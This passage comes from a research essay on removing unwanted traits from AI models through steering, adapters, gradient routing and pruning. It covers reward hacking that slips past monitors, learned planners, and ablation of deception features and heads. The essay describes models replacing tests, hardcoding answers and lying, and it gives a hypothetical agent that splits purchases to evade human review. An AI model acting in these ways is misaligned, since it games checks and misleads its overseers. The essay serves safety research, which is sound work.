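Another method adds a vector along the direction of the unwanted trait during training, then runs the finished model without it. Suppose the training data favour answers that need an activation of 5 along the sycophancy direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the added vector supplies 3, fine-tuning needs to add only 1, and the model ends at 2 instead of 5 once the vector is removed. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the direction during training.

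*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) applied the method to learning new facts and looked for side effects on harmless data. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), Chen and Arditi came to favour the method over steering the finished model because it preserved MMLU scores.

Tang and colleagues then measured how well the steering suppressed the trait. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), which raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained when they repeated the fine-tuning with the strongest steering they tried.

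| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The models stayed coherent and their MMLU scores hardly changed, but the steering also affected how often they refused harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than in hallucination. In Llama, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, but changes this large suggest that the vectors encode more than the named trait.

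A fixed vector adds the same thing to every token, which may be too crude for a complicated trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the vector with a LoRA adapter trained only on examples of the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, attached it while a second LoRA learned the real task, and then discarded it. The first adapter is literally a removable module, and unlike in gradient routing, it is finished before the main training begins.

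Across nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. A version that learned when to apply the frozen addition kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The margins of error were wide. In three cases, including a cipher the model did not yet know, a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait beforehand. The adapters worked in all three, and preventative steering worked in two.

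Riché and colleagues also looked for hidden triggers. If engineers train a model with a prompt that brings out a trait, such as an instruction to misbehave, the model may learn to show the trait whenever it sees a similar prompt. The researchers found many strong triggers after training with prompts, and fewer, weaker ones with the basic adapter. A model can therefore pass tests for a trait because the tests don't resemble the conditions under which it learned the trait.

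### Routing misbehaviour learned through reward

Reinforcement learning produces the kind of trait Ngo worried about most, one that a model acquires because it earns reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by a method its developers did not intend. Developers can penalise hacks that a monitor flags, but every monitor misses some, and the model learns to use the ones it misses.

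In one of their small environments, for example, a model gets 1 point for naming the colour of a banana correctly and, through a flaw in the reward, 0.1 more for including an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty on flagged answers, the model learned the best strategy, which is to say "indeed" every time.

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT. It freezes a trained model and adds two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each training step goes as follows:

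1. The model attempts each task several times with both adapters on, and the monitor flags some of the attempts.
2. The program scores each attempt by how far its reward exceeds the average for unflagged attempts at the same task. Flagged attempts keep their full reward.
3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged one updates only the forget adapter, with a gradient twice as large to make up for the missing update to the other.
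4. The model also practises with the forget adapter off, usually in a separate environment where hacking is impossible.

After training, the engineers delete the forget adapter. Because "actually" and "indeed" earn the same reward, training doesn't push the model toward the word that the monitor misses. But an unflagged "indeed" still scores 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the honest answer, so these cases reinforce hacking in the retain adapter. GRAFT therefore works only if undetected hacks are rare or have little effect on that adapter.

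The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which it had to return its solution with a test program. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number be used once, or changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the replaced tests. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing tests and deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating.

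With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. With the forget adapter deleted, it cheated in any way 1.6% of the time, down from 4.7% before reinforcement learning. When cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Without routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after one of the two adapters was deleted. Preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the resulting model was worse at the puzzles.

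The forget adapter had also learned something more general than the flagged hack. On programming problems in a similar format, the full model cheated 39.6% of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, a method it could not have practised on the puzzles. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%. But in four of five versions with less familiar instructions, the full model cheated about as often as the starting model, and deleting the adapter lowered its performance by 3 to 7 points.

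Ward and colleagues also tried a version without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved hacking, and only a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for the original model and for one trained on perfectly filtered data. Without such a prompt, most methods rarely led to hacking, and the comparison was inconclusive. The experiment used one training run per method.

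It is unclear how much of this success is due to absorption. In the puzzle experiment, the model found the flagged hack early and kept using it, so it seldom tried the others and the retain adapter had little chance to learn them. This can't explain the cases where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. Having the forget adapter on may also make a hack so predictable that it causes only a small update. Ward and colleagues looked for the pattern of gradient sizes that Shilov's team had reported but did not find a strong version of it.

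GRAFT can also fail when the model hacks too often. In one sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, so it never produced the honest behaviour and could not learn it. Penalizing the hacks worked slightly better because it pushed the model towards other outputs.

### Labels, shared skills and later training

All these methods need a way to recognise the trait before or during the training that would instil it. Missing labels harm them less than they harm filtering, but the first labelled examples still determine what forms in the module. Developers also can't use routing on a trait that a model already has. GRAFT works on finished models, but it deletes only what the new neurons learned, so any tendency to cheat in the frozen weights remains.

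Training may not separate overlapping abilities even when the labels are perfect. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If the core learns that biology from permitted text, deleting a module can't remove it. If the module learns it, deletion also removes useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues expect routing to manage this trade-off better than filtering, but not to avoid it. They also found the results sensitive to which data they routed, where they routed it and how strongly.

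Roland and colleagues have not tested how GRAM modules hold up when a developer gives the model the usual further training to follow instructions or please human raters. That training might strengthen or weaken the separation between the module and the core. If the developer deletes the module first, later training could reward the core for rebuilding the trait, as in Ngo's original plan. If the module stays in place, the trait could spread into the core unless the developer routes the new gradients too.

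Most of the evidence also concerns topics and languages, which engineers can label from the text. The GHOST square and the replaced test programs are closer to dispositions, but a simple program could recognise both. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Ward and colleagues used only monitors with simple, known blind spots. They did not try a language model as the monitor, though a developer would probably need one to catch misbehaviour that no fixed rule can identify.

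## Goal-directed agency as the target

Engineers who want to remove agency can't use a fixed rule to tell whether an action is goal-directed, because the same step towards a door may come from a plan or from habit. They therefore have to look for agency inside the network, and they first need to decide what to look for.

Choosing actions for their expected effect on an outcome requires three things, and engineers could try to remove any of them:

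- **A goal:** a representation of the outcome, such as the place where a box should end up.
- **A planner:** the machinery that predicts what actions would lead to and finds a sequence that reaches the goal.
- **A link to action:** the connections through which a plan determines what the system does.

A system that lost only its goal could still use its planner to pursue another goal. If it lost only the planner, it could still act from habit, responding to each situation without predicting consequences. If only the link between planning and action were missing, the system would form plans but could not carry them out.

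### A network that learned to plan

The best-studied learned planner is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. DeepMind researchers designed this type of network in 2019. The network has about 1.3 million parameters and is trained by reinforcement learning, earning 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and losing 0.1 for each step. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

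The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It runs its three layers three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of activations with one value for each square of the board.

The network solves about 5% more levels if researchers show it the starting position ten times before its first move. It tends to pace back and forth at the start of a level, but Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on several of these studies, told the podcast AXRP that the pacing disappears when researchers give the network extra processing time.

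Clever habits might explain this behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate with extra processing time, and in some levels the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

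Bush and colleagues then wrote different plans into the network's state. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. They used the probes' directions to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or box towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with runs that used random directions of similar size.

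| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random directions varied widely between sets, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the agent clearly acts on these plans, at least in levels built for the test.

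Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers can read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of it directly. In a path channel for pushing right, for example, a high value on a square means that the network intends to push a box right from there. Weights between the path channels extend the plans and choose among them. In simplified form, each update gives a square in that channel

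new value = *a* × (value on the square to the left) + *b* × (value on the square to the right) − *c* × (values for other directions on this square) + (signal from the board)

The *a* term extends a route forwards from a box, and the *b* term extends one backwards from a target. These weights are part of a transition model because they encode where each push would move a box. The signal from the board starts routes near boxes and targets and is negative at walls. The negative value at a wall spreads back along the route and erases it, which lets another route grow.

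The *c* term selects a plan. Suppose that on a box's square "right" has a value of 0.6 and "down" has 0.5, and each update subtracts from each value half of the other. After one update the values are 0.35 and 0.20, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025, so "right" now has ten times the value of "down". Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path values to a value function, which estimates how good an action is. In the slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call them only "sort of a value function".

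Their caution is reasonable, because the path values do not record how long a route is, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The network normally chooses shorter routes because they connect sooner. When the researchers drew a 13-step route and a 7-step route into the network's state, leaving two squares blank on each, the network chose the longer one. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from how the planner works, so an engineer could not remove it by deleting a separate goal.

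### Disabling parts of the planner

To test the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels can't explain the difference.

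They also zeroed the weights between the channels for "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes stayed active, and the network could no longer select one.

These cuts show that the network depends on its planner, but module pruning requires more. Erasing a channel's memory changes no weights, and the zeroed weights were tested on a level built for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues report no retraining after either cut, so their results do not show whether retraining would restore the planner.

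The planner is also a large part of the network, so an engineer who zeroed every path channel would have little left to retrain. Of the 37 channels outside the planner, eight mainly mark the targets, eight hold the next move, and the researchers could not interpret the other 21.

Far fewer channels link the plan to the agent's actions. Four channels pick the next move out of the plan, and four more spread it across the board for the final layers to use. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different move of their choice 99.7% of the time by changing those last four. Zeroing them should stop the agent from acting on its plans, but the planner would remain intact, and retraining could reconnect it, as it could a neuron that has lost only its outgoing weights.

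### A goal that researchers could partly remove

A maze-solving network provides more useful evidence on removing a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

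The network's choice depends partly on the maze's layout. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork where the two paths separate, were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

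Mini and colleagues weakened the goal by measuring how cheese changed the network's activations in a maze, then subtracting that change while the network ran. In tests on 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to move towards the cheese. It could still navigate, and it often headed towards the top right, as it normally does when there is no cheese. This is some evidence that engineers can remove one goal and keep the skills that serve it. Deleting the GHOST expert had the same effect in an agent designed for such removal.

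But the subtraction may have hidden the cheese from the network without removing the agent's tendency to seek it, because the effect was often the same as if the network could not detect cheese at that spot. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edits changed activations without retraining, and the agent kept its other unintended goal of reaching the corner.

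Garriga-Alonso thinks mazes demand less planning than Sokoban. In a maze, an agent can turn back after a wrong turn, and a simple rule that keeps filling in dead ends will solve any loop-free maze. The maze results are therefore better evidence about goals than about planners.

### Planning inside language models

Experiments on language models have found much shorter plans. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) say that a model plans if its representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and shapes the words in between. For example, a model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an".

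Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but represent a feed-forward block's computation as a few active features. Zeroing the features for a planned word made the models less likely to choose the right article, "a" or "an", before it. Multiplying those features by five helped in cases where the models had been failing. Both effects occurred almost entirely with words that need "an", the rarer article.

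Rhyming requires a model to plan further ahead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

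Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they boosted the features for a new rhyming word, and the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it easier to reach, so the models showed little sign of working backwards from it.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. In 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding a vector at a single position near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. In a separate test without steering, they removed the first line and the final word of each couplet, then had the model supply the final word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The teams measured the effect on the intermediate words differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

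Models also differ in where the plan is stored. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line instead. A search based on activity could therefore select a place where the plan is readable but doesn't influence the output.

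In Gemma, replacing the output of any one attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing five together switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. Testing heads one at a time would have missed all five.

Choosing a rhyme in advance is much simpler than pursuing a goal in the world, and Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may plan further ahead. A language model can also plan in the text it writes, so removing plans from its activations might not stop it from planning.

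### Whether there is an optimiser to remove

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. If the search took place in a distinct part of the network, engineers could try to delete that part.

There is a good argument that a transformer is unlikely to have a separate part for planning. Search algorithms, like those in chess programs, repeat a simple step many times. A transformer runs each layer only once per token, so it would need a copy of that step in layer after layer. Training may make better use of the space by storing shortcuts, many of which can share neurons through superposition. Similarly, a chess grandmaster with one second to move relies mostly on habits formed through years of deliberate search. If a network works like this, its ability to plan grows gradually as it mixes pieces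 of search with shortcuts, and engineers will find no clearly bounded part to zero.

On this view, a language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could play both. Hanna and Ameisen's results fit this expectation. The Qwen-3 models used different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal.

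The Sokoban network shows that a learned optimiser can exist and that researchers can find it. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a procedure that extends, rejects and selects plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

However, the Sokoban network repeats its layers by design, and its channels have the same layout as the board. It therefore doesn't refute the argument about transformers, which depends on the lack of such repetition. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, which suggests that repetition is less essential. Superposition could favour a general planner, because a layer that can store many functions has room for another copy of a search step. None of this makes the planner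 easy to remove, since it occupies more than half of the channels in the network where researchers understand it best.

Garriga-Alonso had hoped that engineers could disable a planner without understanding most of it. They would look for a set of numbers that score possible futures, where the highest score determines the action. Setting those numbers to zero would prevent long-term goals. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a network could also score actions for something immediate, such as waving an arm. Garriga-Alonso replied that networks would probably handle most short-term goals through stored skills, without explicit scoring. But he had begun to doubt that an AI needs to compare futures to hide its intentions. It might only need the short inference that it must look cooperative now to get what it wants later. He agreed with Filan that getting past complicated safeguards could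 still take a lot of planning.

### Would retraining rebuild the planner?

Suppose engineers do find a planner and zero it. Whether retraining rewards its return depends on

gap = (lowest loss without planning) − (lowest loss with planning)

where both losses are on the retraining tasks. If the gap is large, gradient descent has a reason to build another planner. If it is close to zero, that pressure is absent, but the planner was also contributing little to those tasks. For example, suppose habits can solve 90 of 100 tasks and the other 10 require planning. Retraining on all 100 rewards the network for planning again. Retraining on the 90 doesn't, but it leaves a network that fails the other 10.

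Place names returned and the sunglasses backdoor did not, which fits this pattern. In Sokoban, gradient descent readily finds a planner. The weights that select between routes took their final form within the first 1% of training (19 million of 2 billion steps). A pruned network might need even less training, because it would keep whatever it had learned about recognising boxes and walls.

Making the network smaller may not prevent this. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a one-layer version, run once per move, that played less well but still formed plans and improved them when it had more time. Stopping the retraining early could leave the network unable to benefit from extra thinking time, because in Bush and colleagues' agent that ability emerged at about the same stage of training as clear plans.

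The argument is weaker for language models, because gradient descent may not find a better solution during a short round of retraining. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after using up simpler ways to lower the loss. Ordinary training on text may also make planning less useful, because the model always continues from the correct previous words. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an". In reinforcement learning, a model must continue from its own mistakes, which may make planning more useful. If so, agents would be more likely than text predictors to rebuild a planner, though Ngo expected his technique to apply more straightforwardly to agents.

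If planning really is piecemeal, retraining on tasks that need two or three steps might also restore only the ability to plan that far. But that limit may not hold, because a planner built for short tasks can sometimes handle much longer ones. The Sokoban network trained on 10-by-10 boards but could solve one kind of zigzag level up to 15 by 15, and up to 25 by 25 after researchers multiplied some of its recurrent weights by 1.2.

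Researchers could test the whole argument on this network, which is small enough to retrain many times. They could zero the weights between the path channels, retrain one copy on ordinary levels and another on levels that need only straight pushes, and look for plans in both. If the argument is right, only the copy trained on ordinary levels will plan again, and the other will do badly on hard puzzles.

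### Removing one goal, or accepting a weaker system

Engineers who need a capable agent could keep the planner and remove a particular goal. The removal is most likely to last if the useful tasks don't reward that goal. For example, the agent wouldn't be rewarded for seeking cheese if its new job were to reach an exit.

Module pruning is much less promising for a broadly useful goal such as gathering resources. A good planner doesn't need a stored preference for resources, because it can work out each time that they would help. Deleting the preference would leave that reasoning in place. Retraining can also give the planner a new goal that nobody intended, just as training with cheese near the corner produced a network that sometimes went to the corner instead of to the cheese.

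A developer could instead accept a system that plans less. Planning probably adds little to the performance of a translation system or a spam filter, so if broad pre-training had produced a planner, it might not return after pruning. But a developer who wants an agent to complete long projects with little supervision would be removing the ability that makes the agent useful.

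## Deception as the target

Removing deception seems to sacrifice less usefulness than removing agency. An agent that can't plan is much less useful, but few users would object if an assistant stopped deceiving them. Deception is harder to define, though, because a statement can be false without deceiving anyone, or mislead despite being true.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without deciding whether a model has beliefs. A model's output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of something that could be inferred from its training data or the conversation, and if misleading a trusting reader would help the model carry out its instructions. Repeating a common mistake from the training data doesn't meet the first condition. Writing a false sentence at the user's request doesn't meet the second, because the user knows the sentence is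 false. Two of the main experiments on removing deception nevertheless used requested falsehoods.

### Cyclic ablation

*Cyclic Ablation*, by Eduard Kapelko, comes close to Ngo's procedure because it alternates cutting and retraining. Kapelko used DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and had GPT-4 write 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. He defined deception as deliberately giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. He then trained sparse autoencoders on the feed-forward blocks in layers 2 and 3 and repeated these steps for ten cycles:

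1. Run the current model on both sets of statements and score every feature.
2. Remove the features with the highest scores, up to 50 at a time, with a limit on how far perplexity may rise. To remove a feature, zero the autoencoder weights that write it back into the layer's output, so that the output has no component in that feature's direction.
3. Fine-tune the model for five epochs on the false statements only.
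4. Measure the deception score and perplexity again.

The score for each feature was

score = (highest activation on false statements) / (mean activation on true statements + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The overall deception score fell sharply after each removal, then returned to its earlier level or higher within a few epochs. It showed no lasting decline over the ten cycles. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concluded that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

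The formula is a poor way to find features specific to false statements, because it compares a maximum with a mean. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 on one statement in every hundred, true or false, and zero on the rest. Ignoring ε, it scores 10/0.1 = 100, although it doesn't distinguish the two sets. A feature with an activation of 5 on every false statement and 1 on every true one separates them perfectly but scores only 5. Some of the features Kapelko removed may therefore have had little to do with falsehood. He suggested removing random features as a control but did not do so.

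The score also measures activations, not how often the model states falsehoods, which is what matters. The activations are also hard to compare over time. When Kapelko blocked the same features throughout, perplexity rose to 120 after the first round of fine-tuning. He concluded that the training had changed what the features represented, and then chose new features in each cycle. But a score taken after fine-tuning is still doubtful if it comes from an autoencoder trained beforehand.

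The rise in perplexity is weak evidence that deception and language ability are entangled. Most of the rise happened during fine-tuning, and over ten cycles the model went through the 1,000 false statements 50 times. That much repetition could make a small model worse at predicting Wikipedia even without pruning. Kapelko could have checked this by giving an unpruned copy the same training.

The main problem with the experiment as a test of Ngo's proposal is its third step, which deliberately retrained the model to produce false statements. Recovery shows only that the network could relearn the task, as DistilBERT did with place names. A fairer test would retrain the pruned model on ordinary text, alongside a copy with random features removed, and check both models' answers during retraining. With a model this small, that would take very little compute.

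### Twelve attention heads

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, worked with a model about a hundred times larger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They distinguished lying from hallucination by asking factual questions with and without an instruction or incentive to lie:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(true answer)

P(lying) = 1 − P(true answer, given a reason to lie)

The main removal test used questions with a hallucination rate below 10% and a lying rate above 90%. The model could therefore answer them correctly, but nearly always gave false answers when told to lie.

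The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for lying by setting outputs to zero and measuring how likely the true answer became. Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the user's question and their reply. When the researchers told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, the middle layers were already predicting "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at these tokens. Attention brought in the subject of the question around layer 10 and words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The result reached the last token before the reply around layer 13. Blocking this flow of information made the model worse at lying.

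Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen one at a time by a greedy search, reduced lying to about the rate of hallucination. The effect also carried over to longer answers. When asked for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, the original model described him as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

This result is much cleaner than Kapelko's. It shows that a small set of heads can be necessary for lying on request, but those heads may carry the instruction to lie without controlling deception in general. A model that can't pass the word "lie" from the prompt to its answer will answer truthfully by default, but it might still deceive a user without being told to. Researchers could check this by testing whether cutting the same heads stops the model from following other instructions, such as writing an answer in character.

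Huan and colleagues also steered the model towards honesty by adding a direction to its activations in layers 10 to 15. Honest answers rose from 20% to 60% despite the instruction to lie, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. These MMLU figures are for steering, so they do not measure the effect of zeroing the heads on accuracy. The researchers did not retrain the model after removing the heads.

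In their most realistic test, a model acted as a salesperson for a product with known flaws and talked to a buyer for three rounds. Steering the model towards honesty reduced its sales, but it still sold more than models made equally honest by prompting. Since lying helped to sell the product, retraining a pruned model on sales alone could reward it for lying again.

### Features with "deception" in their labels

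Sparse autoencoder features offer a more specific target than attention heads, if their labels are right. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features labelled as deception in a game where the model secretly leads one of two teams. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played only a few games.

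In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features whose automatically generated labels concerned deception. With the features turned fully down, the model still claimed to be a "Snail" when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature labelled as relating to bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so the method could suppress a topic. These were preliminary tests with small samples. If the researchers adjusted the features one at a time, other features with the same function could also have hidden an effect.

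Another study of the same model, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), found that such features do affect truthfulness. It adjusted two to four features related to deception or role-play at once. On a truthfulness benchmark, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than it was without steering. Suppressing the features also made the model claim to be conscious in nearly every trial of a separate test that directed its attention to its own processing. Nobody can check that claim, so it is hard to call the change an improvement in honesty.

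Both studies used a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Their results could differ because the feature affects how the model answers factual questions but isn't needed to work out which claim wins a game. The label may also describe what the feature responds to in text rather than what the model does. A feature can be active when a model reads about a con artist but not when the model misleads someone. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features labelled as deception and betrayal in a Gemma model were inactive during most of its lies, while one for secrecy was reliably active.

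They also grouped responses to 149 insider-trading prompts by whether the model made the illegal trade. Unlabelled features worked much better for separating these groups than the deception labels had in the game. But the top features in the smaller model they analysed concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Removing these features would probably damage the model's knowledge of finance and might leave its honesty unchanged.

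### What developers report

Developers use similar features mostly to study and monitor their models. Anthropic describes features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used features to monitor samples of that model's later training for deception and reward hacking.

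Anthropic has also intervened on features, but by changing activations while a model runs. None of these accounts describes zeroing weights to remove deception. Developers do not publish everything they try, so the lack of a published account is only weak evidence that they have not tried it.

### Honest work needs the same skills

To deceive someone deliberately, a system has to track what is true, model what that person believes, and predict how a statement would change that belief. Huan and colleagues cite psychological research that links effective lying to reasoning about other people's beliefs.

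Honest work also requires modeling other people's beliefs. A tutor has to notice that a pupil thinks −3 is greater than −2 and predict which explanation will help. A fraud detector has to infer what a scam email is meant to make its reader believe. If an engineer removed the neurons that model other people's beliefs, the system might deceive less, but it would also teach badly and miss scams.

There is a further argument that a system can mislead people without any part devoted to deception. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a laboratory, and engineers have removed everything that responds to thoughts of misleading people. The agent then goes through these steps:

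1. It notices that large orders take a week longer than small ones. This happens because a person reviews the large orders, but the agent doesn't need to know that.
2. It treats the delay as a scheduling problem and tries orders of different sizes.
3. It finds that orders below a certain size go through immediately, and it splits every large purchase accordingly.

The agent has misled the reviewer about what the laboratory is buying. It did so by looking for patterns, testing alternatives and dividing a task into parts, and removing those skills would severely impair it.

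On this view, deception occurs when a system has a goal, misleading someone would help it reach that goal, and nothing stops it from finding or using that strategy. Pruning a deception module changes only the last condition. It blocks the methods of deception that the system was using when engineers examined it, but a more capable system can combine its skills in new ways. A pruned model might therefore be honest when engineers test it and deceptive after further training, even if the old module never re-forms.

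This argument is theoretical, and it is strongest for systems with a general ability to plan. Language models seem to plan in a more piecemeal way, so today's models may depend more on patterns that engineers could remove. However, agents can also plan in the text they write.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* argues that engineers should care whether people are deceived, not only whether the model is trying to deceive them. It suggests specifying the model's goals much more strongly. If a model wanted people to have an accurate picture, it could use its planning ability to notice that splitting the orders would mislead the reviewer. Module pruning cannot supply such a goal, because it only removes things.

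### Ability and disposition

A system has the ability to deceive if some prompt or situation can lead it to deceive. Its disposition to deceive is how readily it does so in the situations it normally encounters. Most people can lie but often don't, so engineers might be able to remove a model's disposition to deceive while keeping its understanding of truth and other people's beliefs.

Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's willingness to deceive can change separately from its ability to deceive. GPT-4o became more deceptive after Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned it on insecure code, which teaches little about how to mislead people. The training probably made the model more willing to use an ability it already had, as if it had taken on a different persona.

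Steering with persona vectors changed sycophancy while hardly affecting MMLU scores, which supports this idea for that trait. The features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu restricted are closer to a suitable target for pruning, but misalignment returned by other routes after longer training.

The experiments on Llama fit the same distinction. Steering changed how often Huan's model lied in answer to questions it could answer correctly, so it must have changed how the model used knowledge it already had. But this does not show that the disposition to lie is stored in a set of weights that can be removed. A direction in a model's activations can depend on weights throughout the network, so zeroing a few of them may not remove it.

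The disposition to deceive is still a better target than the ability to deceive, because removing it need not make the model less capable. Whether it returns depends on whether the retraining rewards it. A dishonest character that the model copied from its training text might not return, but lying to customers probably would if the retraining rewards sales.

*Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* makes a related distinction between AI that deceives people and AI that is deceptively aligned. An AI trained to increase the balance of a real bank account might deceive people for money without hiding anything from its developers. A deceptively aligned AI produces the outputs that training rewards in order to hide a different motive. Engineers can build a forget set from examples of the first AI's lies, but the second AI's behaviour during training may look entirely good, which leaves them no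 obvious examples to use. Retraining might also fail to remove whatever was left of the motive after pruning, because the model would already be giving the answers that training rewards.

### Why passing honesty tests proves little

After a removal, engineers would naturally ask the model many questions and check for lies. This can show that the model still lies, but it can't easily show that the deception is gone.

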